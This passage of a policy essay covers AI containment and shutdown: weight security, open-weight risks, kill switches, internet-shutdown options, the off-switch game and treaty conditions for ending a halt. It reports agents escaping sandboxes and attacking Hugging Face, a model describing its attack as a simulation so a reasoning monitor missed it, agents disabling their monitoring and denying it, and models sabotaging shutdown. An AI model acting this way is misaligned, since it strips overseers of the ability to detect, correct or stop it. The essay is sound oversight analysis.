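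Late detection is therefore the clearest failure, and better monitoring should help. But Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the attack by Mythos 5, because the monitor relied on the model's reasoning, which described everything as a simulation. Developers need monitors that also check a model's actions, such as the connections it opens and the data it sends.

### Why no test can be perfect

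Some researchers argue that complete containment is impossible whatever engineers do. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrián and colleagues, 2021) considers a checker that examines a program before anyone runs it. For any program and input, the checker would have to correctly determine in finite time whether running the program would harm people.

Their proof uses the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can answer this for every program. Suppose someone had a perfect harm checker and wanted to know whether program T finishes on input I. They could write a new program with two steps:

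1. Run T on I.
2. If T finishes, do something harmful.

The new program causes harm only if T finishes, so a perfect harm checker could determine whether T finishes for every T and I. Turing showed that no program can do this, so the perfect harm checker can't exist. Because a superintelligence could in principle run any program, Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that no general procedure can decide whether one is harmless. They also conclude that no general procedure can decide whether a machine is superintelligent.

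The proof is sound, but it applies to a checker that must always answer and never make a mistake. A developer can instead use a checker that sometimes gives no verdict, and run only the programs it approves. Such a checker would reject some harmless programs, which might be acceptable. The theorem doesn't establish how many. For systems as complex as today's frontier models, it could be nearly all of them, since nobody can yet determine a model's aims from its weights.

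Another reply is that real computers have limited memory, whereas Turing's proof assumes an unlimited amount. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so a checker could in principle follow a program until it finished or returned to an earlier state. This doesn't help in practice, because a machine with only 300 bits already has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe, and the checker would also have to predict how people respond to the program's output.

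Containment often doesn't depend on predicting what a system will do. A computer with no connection to the outside can't attack Hugging Face, whatever program it runs. But an isolated system is of little use, so operators open connections. AISI's agents, for example, had internet access so that they could download tools. Even a well-isolated system could mislead its operators through its answers. Engineers can limit and monitor these channels without solving the halting problem, and the theorem doesn't explain why OpenAI left its monitors off. The theorem does mean that regulators shouldn't expect a test that can determine, for every possible system, whether it is safe.

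### Keeping the weights from being stolen

A sandbox protects outsiders from a model, but the model's weights also need protection from thieves and from a misaligned model that might try to copy them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists both sandboxes and weight security among its barriers against misaligned models. Anthropic says none of its models copied themselves out in the incidents it disclosed in July, and OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack mentions no theft of weights. But OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters, which suggests a skilled human intruder might have got the same access.

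The usual scale for the security of model weights comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), which also identified 38 ways to attack them. Each of the scale's five levels is defined by the strongest attacker that a developer at that level should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur |
| SL2 | A professional hacker who spends a few weeks and up to $10,000 |
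| SL3 | A criminal group or an insider, with about ten experts and $1 million |
| SL4 | A routine operation by a leading intelligence agency, with about 100 people and $10 million |
| SL5 | A top-priority operation by the most capable states, with about 1,000 people and $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues warned that developers would need to invest much more over several years to stop the most capable states. Google DeepMind's safety framework of September 2025 recommends protection in line with SL2 for models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. These recommendations don't show what protection Google had in place.

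Anthropic adopted the ASL-3 standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The standard is meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders. It excludes sophisticated insiders and governments that specifically target the company, so it isn't meant to reach the top two levels of RAND's scale. Ryan Greenblatt, who later investigated the Hugging Face attack, objected at the time that Anthropic had weakened the standard about a week before announcing compliance. Under the new wording, the company no longer had to withstand theft by employees with access to systems that process the weights. Greenblatt was criticizing what Anthropic promised rather than how well its controls worked, which is much harder for outsiders to check.

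ASL-3 includes a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold a model's weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored in two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A thief with a connection of one gigabit a second could copy it in about four and a half hours. At a hundredth of that speed, the theft would take more than 18 days. OpenAI took eight days to notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face. With a similar delay, it would have noticed the slower theft before the copy was complete, but not the faster one. The limit wouldn't stop an employee who carried the weights out on a disk.

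Attackers don't always need to steal a model's weights to use it. The Next Web reports that unauthorised users got access to Mythos, which Anthropic offers only to selected partners. Anthropic can block such users once it finds them because the model still runs on machines it controls, but it couldn't block people from using a stolen copy.

### After a model is published

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control of them. Anyone can download the file, store it offline and pass it on. A government could order websites to remove the model or prosecute people who use it for crime, but it couldn't find every copy. The June letter that took Fable 5 off the market would have achieved little if Anthropic had published the model's weights.

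Publishing a model also lets users remove its safeguards. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) retrained Meta's open model so that it stopped refusing harmful requests, using one graphics processor and less than $200. Developers have since looked for safeguards that are harder to remove. If someone finds a way around those safeguards, the developer can repair a closed model, as Anthropic did when it added a new filter to Fable 5, but can't repair a published one.

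*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that critics should count only the risk that publishing a model adds to what people could already do with search engines and other software. Open weights let independent researchers study a model and users keep their data on their own machines. This is a good case for publishing models that add little to what criminals can already do, but it is weaker for a model as good at hacking as those in the July incidents.

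How soon such a model will be openly available depends on how far open models trail closed ones. General estimates measure this lag as the time an open model takes to match a closed model's scores across many kinds of test. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a range of four to eight months. Both estimates are about a year old, so the gap may have changed.

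The only recent estimate specific to hacking is the joint American and British assessment that Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, was about six months behind. It covers one model, and a developer's lag in hacking could differ from its lag in biology. If the six-month lag held, an open model could match GPT-5.6 Sol's performance in the July tests by about January 2027. OpenAI expects open-source models to reach comparable capabilities soon. Matching the internal research model that led the attack on Hugging Face might take longer, because OpenAI never released it for competitors to learn from.

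Keeping a model closed doesn't fully contain its capabilities, because competitors can train their own models on its answers. It does give defenders some time. With a lag of about six months, organisations that use Mythos to find flaws in their own software have that long to repair most of them before anyone can download a model with similar skills. Large technology companies may manage this, but hospitals and local governments often take longer than six months to install repairs that already exist.

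## Can a running system be shut down?

Someone could stop a running AI system at several points, ranging from ending a customer's session, which takes a second, to switching off the global internet, which nobody has ever done. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that no single red button covers them all, because powerful models run on many computers at once. A wider shutdown reaches more copies of a system, but it takes longer, needs more people to cooperate and interrupts more services unrelated to the danger.

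| What to stop | Who can do it | Rough speed | What else stops | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session or agent | Customer or developer | Seconds | One task | The agent has left software running elsewhere |
| An account | Developer | Seconds to minutes | All of that customer's work | The user opens another account |
| A model on its developer's systems | Developer, perhaps under government orders | Minutes to hours | Every product built on the model | Someone else has a copy |
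| A data centre | Its operator | Minutes to hours | Other customers' services | Copies run in other data centres |
| Licensed chips | Whoever issues the licences | When the current licence expires | All other work on those chips | Copies run on chips that need no licence |
| A national network | Government and network companies | Hours to days | Payments, public services, most businesses | Copies already run on both sides of the border |
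| The global internet | Many governments and companies together | A day or more | Nearly everything that depends on it | The system finds other routes or needs no connection |

Most of these speeds are estimates, since nobody has tried the larger shutdowns against an AI system.

### While the developer still has control

Some companies that use AI agents can already stop them individually. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that halts one request, session or agent, or everything in a company's account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. Ending the session, for example, wouldn't have removed the malicious software that Anthropic's Mythos 5 spread to 15 real systems during a test.

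OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company stops models in its own research. A likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers an alert to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In early July, by contrast, staff resumed testing even though they hadn't understood a warning sign. OpenAI aims to send alerts within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so about an hour could pass between detection and a required pause. It estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored.

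Control Room, a system OpenAI introduced in November, stops a research job within 35 seconds of a decision to do so, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. Each job has its own identification number, and the software that runs the model checks that the job still has permission before the model produces any output. Other programs in a stopped job may keep running, but they get nothing more from the model, CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from temporarily stored permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. If Control Room fails, frontier research models stop answering until it works again, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

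With this design, OpenAI doesn't have to rely on a misbehaving job to stop itself. But the 35 seconds don't include the time taken to decide on a shutdown, and OpenAI has published no independent test results. A stolen copy on someone else's software would run without requesting permission from Control Room.

OpenAI also replayed its records of the July attack through its new monitors. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors raised an alert about half an hour after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A response within an hour would have been quick enough. In a real escape in September, the monitors flagged the problem within 15 minutes and a member of staff began reviewing it three minutes later. Even so, the company's kill switch failed,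 according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

OpenAI eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". It told two members of Congress in September that its engineers were working on them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). An automatic stop could save half an hour, but every false alarm would interrupt legitimate work. If OpenAI ran 10,000 jobs a day and its monitors wrongly flagged one in a thousand, they would stop ten legitimate jobs daily. Researchers can restart a job, but a hospital that depended on the same model would have much more trouble coping with sudden stops.

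A shutdown procedure helps only if someone notices the problem. Axios reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, the company's monitor missed the same 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal monitoring while doing their tasks and that one had then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

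The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would make some stop procedures compulsory. It would apply to developers that earn at least $500 million a year from models that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. They would have to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off its users and shut it down. After a serious incident, the homeland security secretary could order a developer to take these steps and fine it up to $20 million a day for disobeying. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the government would have no switch of its own.

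Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, thinks it very unlikely that officials could use such a power immediately against a cyber intrusion. He also warns in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that companies might do the minimum the law required and stop competing on safety. The bill's procedure supports his first point, because the secretary would have to determine that an incident had occurred and consult two other officials, and companies would have 15 days to report an incident.

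The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. OpenAI could therefore argue that the law wouldn't have applied to the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test. The bill's sponsors introduced it days after OpenAI disclosed its role in that attack, but the published draft is dated 13 July, before the disclosure, which may explain the gap. The bill was still in committee in early September.

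### Whether a machine would leave its switch alone

A capable model might also resist being stopped. In 2025, some OpenAI models interfered with their own shutdown in experiments by Palisade Research, according to Tom's Hardware's *Latest OpenAI models 'sabotaged a shutdown mechanism' despite commands to the contrary*. The off-switch game, a simple game theory problem, shows when a machine would have a reason not to interfere.

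Suppose a machine has the same goals as its user but is unsure whether an action would help. It estimates a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to the user and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. If the machine disables its off switch and acts, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it leaves the switch working and proposes the action instead, a user who knows the action's true value will allow it if it is good and stop the machine if it is bad, which is worth 0. The expected value is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

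0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The machine does better by deferring to the user, because the user prevents its mistakes. This advantage shrinks as the machine becomes more confident that the action is good and as the user becomes more likely to make mistakes. Let p be that confidence and e the chance that the user decides wrongly. Acting is then worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10p − 10e, so the machine should defer only if e is less than 1 − p.

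| Machine's confidence | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a user who is never wrong | Value of deferring to a user who is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

A machine that is certain its action is right gains nothing by deferring to even a perfect user, so any small loss from waiting would give it a reason to disable its off switch. If the user is wrong one time in ten, the machine does better by acting without waiting once it is more than 90% confident. That confidence may also be misplaced if the machine, like Anthropic's models, interprets evidence in whatever way lets it finish the task.

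The game also assumes that the machine has the same goal as the user. If its goal is different, the user's judgement doesn't help it achieve that goal, and the switch only gets in the way. Developers can't yet reliably give a model the goal they choose, so they need a switch that the model can't interfere with.

### Data centres, chips and national borders

If a copy of a model is running outside its developer's control, someone has to turn off the hardware or cut its connections. A data centre's operator can turn off the machines, but models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres, as Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) notes. Turning off a whole site would also interrupt service for its other customers.

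Labour MP Alex Sobel's amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would allow regulations that let a minister order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems in them, during an AI emergency. The proposal concerns catastrophic risks to lives, essential services or national security, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the House of Lords. A British minister can't order the shutdown of a data centre in Virginia, even if British hospitals depend on it. ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* argues that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology.

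If chips needed a valid licence to work, an authority could stop them without knowing exactly where they are. If the authority stopped renewing 30-day licences, a chip would keep working for 15 days on average. One-day licences would be faster, but an outage at the licensing authority could then stop every honest user's chips within a day. The Center for a New American Security, which proposed such licences, thinks that existing versions of the technology need better protection against tampering and that countries would have to coordinate to put the mechanism in all advanced chips. Even then, a model could run on older chips without it.

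A government can also cut its country off from the rest of the internet. Egypt's government did this within hours in January 2011, but the United States has far more networks. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, suggests the US government might isolate the country by taking control of all the American "Tier 1" providers, the largest networks, which form the internet's backbone. This would make it harder for an AI to spread across the border, but copies on both sides would keep running.

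### Shutting down the global internet

Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, examined what the United States could do alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread around the world. He assumes the AI threatens humanity or the survival of the US government and can keep working without human maintainers. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, and considers three ways to shut down the internet.

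The first targets routing. Networks use the border gateway protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach. If every Tier 1 provider withdrew its announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But many of these providers are outside the United States, nobody publishes a complete list of them, and automatic systems might reverse such a large change. The US government could instead try to revoke the digital certificates that a newer system, BGPSec, uses to check routes, but few networks have adopted it. Vermeer also thinks a highly capable AI could set up new routes through smaller networks.

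The domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses, might be an easier target. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers. Nine of these organisations are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Even if all 13 servers stopped, most lookups would keep working for about a day, because other servers store copies of the records. An AI could also use numerical addresses directly, so losing DNS might hinder the AI less than the people fighting it.

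Cutting physical connections would be harder to get around but much more difficult to organise. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and certain groups of cables would disrupt a large majority of traffic. Satellites and private connections would still work. Disconnecting every exchange point would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and nearly all the countries involved would have to agree.

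None of these methods would remove the AI from the computers it already occupied. People would have to do that separately, without the internet to coordinate their work. Meanwhile, banks, traffic systems, public safety services and much of industry would lose connections they depend on.

### Nuclear pulses and AI hunters

A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics over a wide area. At its peak of 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, which could be enough to destroy small components. But a single explosion exposes only about 100,000 square kilometres to more than three quarters of the peak strength. Vermeer calculates that covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, with pauses to let the atmosphere recover. Covering a tenth of the world's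 land would take about 150.

For such an attack to make sense, the pulse would first have to disable enough of the equipment the AI relied on. Nobody can know this without setting off a pulse. A windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field inside to a tenth of its strength outside. The United States would also need enough suitable warheads and missiles. Finally, the attack would have to harm the AI more than it harmed the people fighting it, who would lose power and communications while the AI might recover from shielded backups.

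Finally, other nuclear powers would have to refrain from retaliating, even though the attack would look exactly like a nuclear first strike. The United States would have to convince them of its intentions beforehand, which conflicts with the aim of acting alone and quickly. Vermeer concludes that meeting all these conditions may be extremely unlikely.

Vermeer's third option is to send other AI tools after the rogue AI. One kind, "digital vermin", would copy itself from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needed. Another, "hunter/killer AI", would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. Its main advantage is that its makers could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to take whatever computers it could break into. To win, though, a hunter might need so much independence that people couldn't control it. Vermeer considers these tools more likely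 to work than the other options, but they are still highly speculative.

He concludes that none of the three options is reliable, even in combination. He recommends planning with other countries before a crisis and, above all, preventing one. His conclusion depends heavily on how capable he assumes the AI to be. An AI that could survive without people and reroute the internet would defeat most responses, whereas one that still needed large data centres would be vulnerable to the local measures he leaves out. In a separate essay, *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that even a superintelligence would be limited by computation, information theory and physics.

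### When nobody knows who is attacking

Officials also must know what they are fighting before they can choose which systems to shut down. RAND tested this in an exercise called "Robot Insurgency", which it ran four times in 2025 and described that October. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts. In each two-hour session, they played the president's senior national security advisers.

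At the start of the exercise, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second round, set a week later, participants learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories.

During the first round, participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted China in an international coalition. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's rapid help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

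Participants found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. But they didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or whether the government could shut them down selectively. According to RAND, once they learned that AI agents were responsible, many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far. Participants wanted faster analysis of AI attacks, tougher infrastructure and a detailed plan drawn up in advance.

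RAND wrote the week's delay and the agents' spread into the scenario, so the exercise can't show how likely either is. But the delay is plausible, since OpenAI took nine days to trace the July attack to its own agents, even with full access to its records. A government without that access could take longer and might prepare for the wrong enemy in the meantime.

### What makes a system stoppable

The number of copies matters because responders have to find all of them. If they have a 99% chance of stopping each copy, independently of the others, they have about a 90% chance of stopping all copies when there are ten. With 1,000 copies, they would almost certainly miss at least one, which could start spreading again.

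Copies are easier to find if they need unusual hardware. A model whose weights take up two terabytes would need 25 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold them. It wouldn't fit on a home computer, and most advanced AI chips have known owners, who could search for it and shut it down if they were willing to cooperate. But a hostile government or a criminal group could keep a stolen copy running unnoticed on a small cluster. Copies of a smaller model that ran on a single gaming card would be harder to find because they could be on any of millions of computers.

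The number of copies depends partly on how early someone notices the escape. A two-terabyte model takes only 27 minutes to copy over a connection of ten gigabits a second, so the theft could be complete within OpenAI's response time of about an hour. If an escaped model then doubled its copies every day, there would be 256 after eight days, the time OpenAI took to notice the July attack. With the same 99% chance of stopping each copy, responders would have only about an 8% chance of stopping them all. After one day, there would be two copies, and responders would have a 98% chance of stopping both.

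## Who should decide on a stop, and when should it end?

An escaped model is easiest to stop in its first hours, which is a reason to let one official act without anyone else's approval. But whoever has that power can misuse it. Stopping one company's model gives its competitors time to catch up. A government could also shut down the models of a company it has quarrelled with, or a service its critics rely on.

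The June order barred only foreigners from access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so it favoured one country's citizens, at least formally. Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the order disproportionate. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that critics argued it gave Chinese open-source developers time to close the gap. OpenAI limited the release of its new models the same month at the government's request, and warned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default".

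### Who could hold the power

The table compares five possible decision-makers. The entries for the two international bodies are guesses, since neither exists with this power.

| Who decides | Speed | Knowledge | Answers to | Risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company board | Hours | The most, if executives pass it on | Shareholders | High, because the company profits from continuing |
| National agency | Hours to weeks | Company disclosures and its own tests | Government, legislature and courts | Industry lobbying or pressure from the president |
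| Court | Days for an emergency ruling, years for a final one | Whatever the two sides present | Higher courts | Low, but someone has to sue first |
| US–China council | Hours if both agree, never if one refuses | Inspectors' findings and both countries' intelligence | Two governments | Each member can protect its own projects |
| Wider international body | Probably weeks or months | Whatever members share | Many governments | Members may trade votes |

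Companies already make some of these decisions. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer signs off a risk assessment before each more powerful training run, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark has suggested that the law may need to require a kill switch that a third party can verify (Rai, *AI firms may need mandatory 'kill switches', says Anthropic co-founder*). Verification would prove that a company can stop its model but would not guarantee that it does so.

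Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supports placing evaluators inside AI companies but warns against concentrating oversight in a handful of companies (The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*). The security researcher Gary McGraw doubts that such evaluators can be independent. He compares them to cult members reporting on their own cult and would rather make companies disclose their training data and tests (The Indian Express' *AI kill switch*, 2026). His comparison applies more to evaluators whom the company chooses and pays than to those a regulator appoints.

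Amodei wants the agency that blocks unsafe models to work like the Federal Aviation Administration (Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*). The AI Kill Switch Act goes further in defining when an agency may act. According to Anadolu, its triggers include unintended conduct that causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage, and a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down. Orders would have to be proportionate, so officials might first limit access or cut a model's computing power.

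Adam Thierer told Reason that such a power is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an emergency. The numerical triggers would be hard to misuse. But another trigger is a model pursuing a goal its developer never intended, and a hostile official could interpret that broadly enough to include many ordinary faults.

Courts can restrain such an official, though not always quickly or consistently. After the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, the company sued in two courts. An appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the label, but a federal judge paused it, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). The underlying suit was still undecided in July.

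Since none of the five does well on every count, dividing the power makes sense. An agency could order an immediate stop that lapses after a few weeks unless a judge confirms it. The agency would then have to explain its reasons to the judge, in secret if necessary. Emergency limits in MIRI's draft treaty lapse in a similar way, but the arrangement works less well between rival states, because either the United States or China could make a limit lapse by withholding its approval, even if the danger was real.

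### Surveillance and concentrated power

A halt might require governments to monitor people as well as machines. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists monitoring AI researchers' computers and activities among the measures a halt might need. Ideally, ordinary people's computers would be exempt, but they might not be if advanced models had already spread or if dangerous work needed very little computing power. Dangerous work could need that little within years if algorithms keep improving at their past rate.

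Critics conclude that a halt would give governments the tools of a police state. The Blaze's opinion piece *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) adds that a multinational regime could bring foreign speech restrictions into the United States. A limit on computing power wouldn't bring in such restrictions, but MIRI's proposed ban on publishing some AI research would restrict speech directly.

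MIRI's research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), calls centralised control of computing "a major risk of authoritarian control" and leaves open how to avoid it. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because a private company will probably build superintelligence with little public oversight and, if the system is aligned, perhaps one to ten people will control the most powerful technology in history. They would limit abuse of the treaty by defining each authority narrowly, making its use transparent and sharing control between countries. They also point out that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance.

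This reply depends on someone succeeding at alignment, which MIRI thinks unlikely with current methods. If alignment fails, nobody controls the superintelligence, and the danger is extinction rather than tyranny. The reply is thus aimed mainly at people more optimistic about alignment than MIRI. It also compares a halt with nearly unsupervised development, although a law could put inspectors in AI companies without halting development.

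Supporters of pacing also face this criticism. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a state needs largely the same monitoring to slow or steer AI development as to halt it. Systems based on legal liability or company reports may need much less monitoring.

Critics who call a halt the greater threat to freedom would have to show that its monitoring would spread beyond AI or outlast the danger, and that the resulting power would be worse than the power a superintelligence would give its owner. MIRI would have to show that inspectors could enforce the treaty without searching homes, and that people wrongly accused could appeal to someone independent. It would also need evidence that one company's lead could become permanent. Several developers are now within months of one another, so power is spread more widely than in MIRI's scenario, but that would change if the first to automate its research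 got far ahead of the rest.

### Two ways to be wrong

Someone who decides on a stop can halt a harmless system or let a dangerous one continue. Let p be the chance that the system is dangerous, D the loss if a dangerous system continues and C the loss from stopping a harmless one. Stopping has the lower expected loss when

p > C / (C + D)

If letting a dangerous system run would be 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the decision-maker should stop any system with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous.

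That rule produces many false alarms. Suppose one system in 1,000 is dangerous, and a test catches 90% of dangerous systems but also flags 5% of harmless ones. A flagged system then has only about a 1.8% chance of being dangerous. Officials following the rule would still stop it, so they would stop about 55 harmless systems for every dangerous one. They would be right to do so on these numbers, but companies and the public might soon stop believing the officials.

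Earlier warnings have had this effect. The Blaze cites OpenAI's 2019 decision to withhold the full version of GPT-2, a model that now looks primitive, as a reason to distrust Amodei, who was OpenAI's research director at the time. The delay did little harm, because OpenAI released the full model later that year. The episode is also weak evidence about models that have since broken into real companies' systems.

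Officials can accept more false alarms if each one does less harm. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a developer might have to move services that depend on a stopped model to a backup or an earlier version. A hospital, for example, would keep its service at somewhat lower quality. A stop that ends automatically also limits the damage, though it increases the risk that a dangerous system will resume.

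The people most harmed by a worldwide halt could be those who would have benefited from better AI. Bill Gates, whose foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion over two years on access to AI, expects gains in health care, education and farming. If a five-year halt delayed treatments that would have saved 200,000 lives a year, a million people would die who could have lived. With eight billion people alive, the halt would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 0.013 percentage points. If the treatments would have saved ten million lives a year, that threshold would rise to about 0.6 points.

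By this count, even a modest reduction in the risk of extinction justifies a large sacrifice. But the halt has to reduce the risk after allowing for cheating and any war over its enforcement. The losses would also fall unevenly. Someone who is ill now might die waiting for a treatment, and patients in poor countries would have no vote on a council of two great powers. The exemptions in MIRI's draft would preserve some of the benefits.

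### What earlier treaties say about ending

Continuing a halt after the danger has passed is also a mistake, so a treaty needs a way to end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for models in eight cases: the START, Washington Naval, Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Prohibition and Anti-Ballistic Missile treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement, and the Vienna Convention on ozone with its Montreal Protocol. None of them includes a condition that would end it once its purpose had been achieved. Their exit terms mostly cover a state that wants to leave early, as North Korea did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and the United States did with the Paris Agreement.

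Finke assumes that NATO's members and China agree to cap the computing power used in training, and that none of them can remotely switch off another's chips. They would then gradually raise the cap as certain conditions were met. He judges possible conditions by four properties, in order of importance:

1. Accuracy: the condition is met only when the risk has really fallen, even if companies try to game it.
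2. Preservation of sovereignty: a state can still leave if its view of the risks changes.
3. Verifiability: everyone can agree on whether the condition has been met.
4. Precedent: similar conditions have worked in other treaties.

| Option | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition for relaxing the cap | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
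| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in safety and resilience | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Set the conditions later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

The grade for incidents looks generous. One database that Finke cites recorded 370 incidents in 2025, about one a day, so a condition of no incidents might never be met. Someone who wanted to prolong the halt could also cause an incident on purpose. And a year with few incidents from today's models would be weak evidence that stronger ones are safe.

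Progress in safety is the most accurate criterion for ending a stop, but it is difficult to define. Finke describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours attacking a model's safeguards, and none of them got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty based on such a test would have to specify who attacks the model and for how long.

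Finke therefore recommends imposing the cap immediately and deciding later how to lift it. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions for lifting the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the members would have to approve them. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. After extraordinary events, a member could withdraw with four months' notice, roughly how long the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build. That would let the member respond if an outsider started building one.

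A cap on computing power alone might not hold back capabilities for those five years. If better algorithms kept cutting the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year, a training run at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would after five years match a run of about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. That is 24 times the level at which the EU presumes a systemic risk. Finke acknowledges that models would keep improving under the cap.

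### When MIRI's halt would end

Scher and colleagues' draft has no end date. They suggest four conditions for lifting its restrictions but leave the details open. Judged by Finke's criteria, each condition has a different weakness.

The first is a strong field of alignment research that has been solving problems for years. This is sound in principle, but researchers would build their record on models weak enough for the treaty to allow, and their methods might fail on a superintelligence. Governments would also have to agree on which problems count and how many years are enough.

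The second condition for ending a stop is a consensus among experts that methods for aligning superintelligence work. Experts disagree so widely about the risk that whether governments found a consensus would depend on which experts they asked. A jointly appointed panel with a fixed voting rule would make the condition easier to verify, but governments might not accept the panel's judgement over their own.

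The third condition, strong controls on misuse and the spread of dangerous models, is easier to check because inspectors can test safeguards and count incidents. But meeting it doesn't show that a more capable model would obey its developers.

The last is a single global AI project under international monitoring. Everyone could see whether it existed, but states would have to give up a great deal of control to create it. If the project needed a particular country, that country could prolong the halt by staying out. The project would also need its own rules for when to build more powerful AI, which raises the same problem as deciding when to end the halt.

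Scher and colleagues add that leaders may also want progress on unemployment, concentrated power and international stability. None of these has an obvious endpoint, so a government that wanted to keep the halt for other reasons could always cite one of them.

The two plans also differ in what happens if governments can't agree. Under MIRI's draft, the United States or China could keep the limits in place indefinitely by refusing to raise them, so a deadlock could prolong a needless halt. Under Finke's plan, a major power could end the agreement by refusing to extend it, so a deadlock could restart development too soon. Someone who thinks extinction is far worse than lost benefits should prefer MIRI's default, but a government unsure of the danger is more likely to sign Finke's plan.

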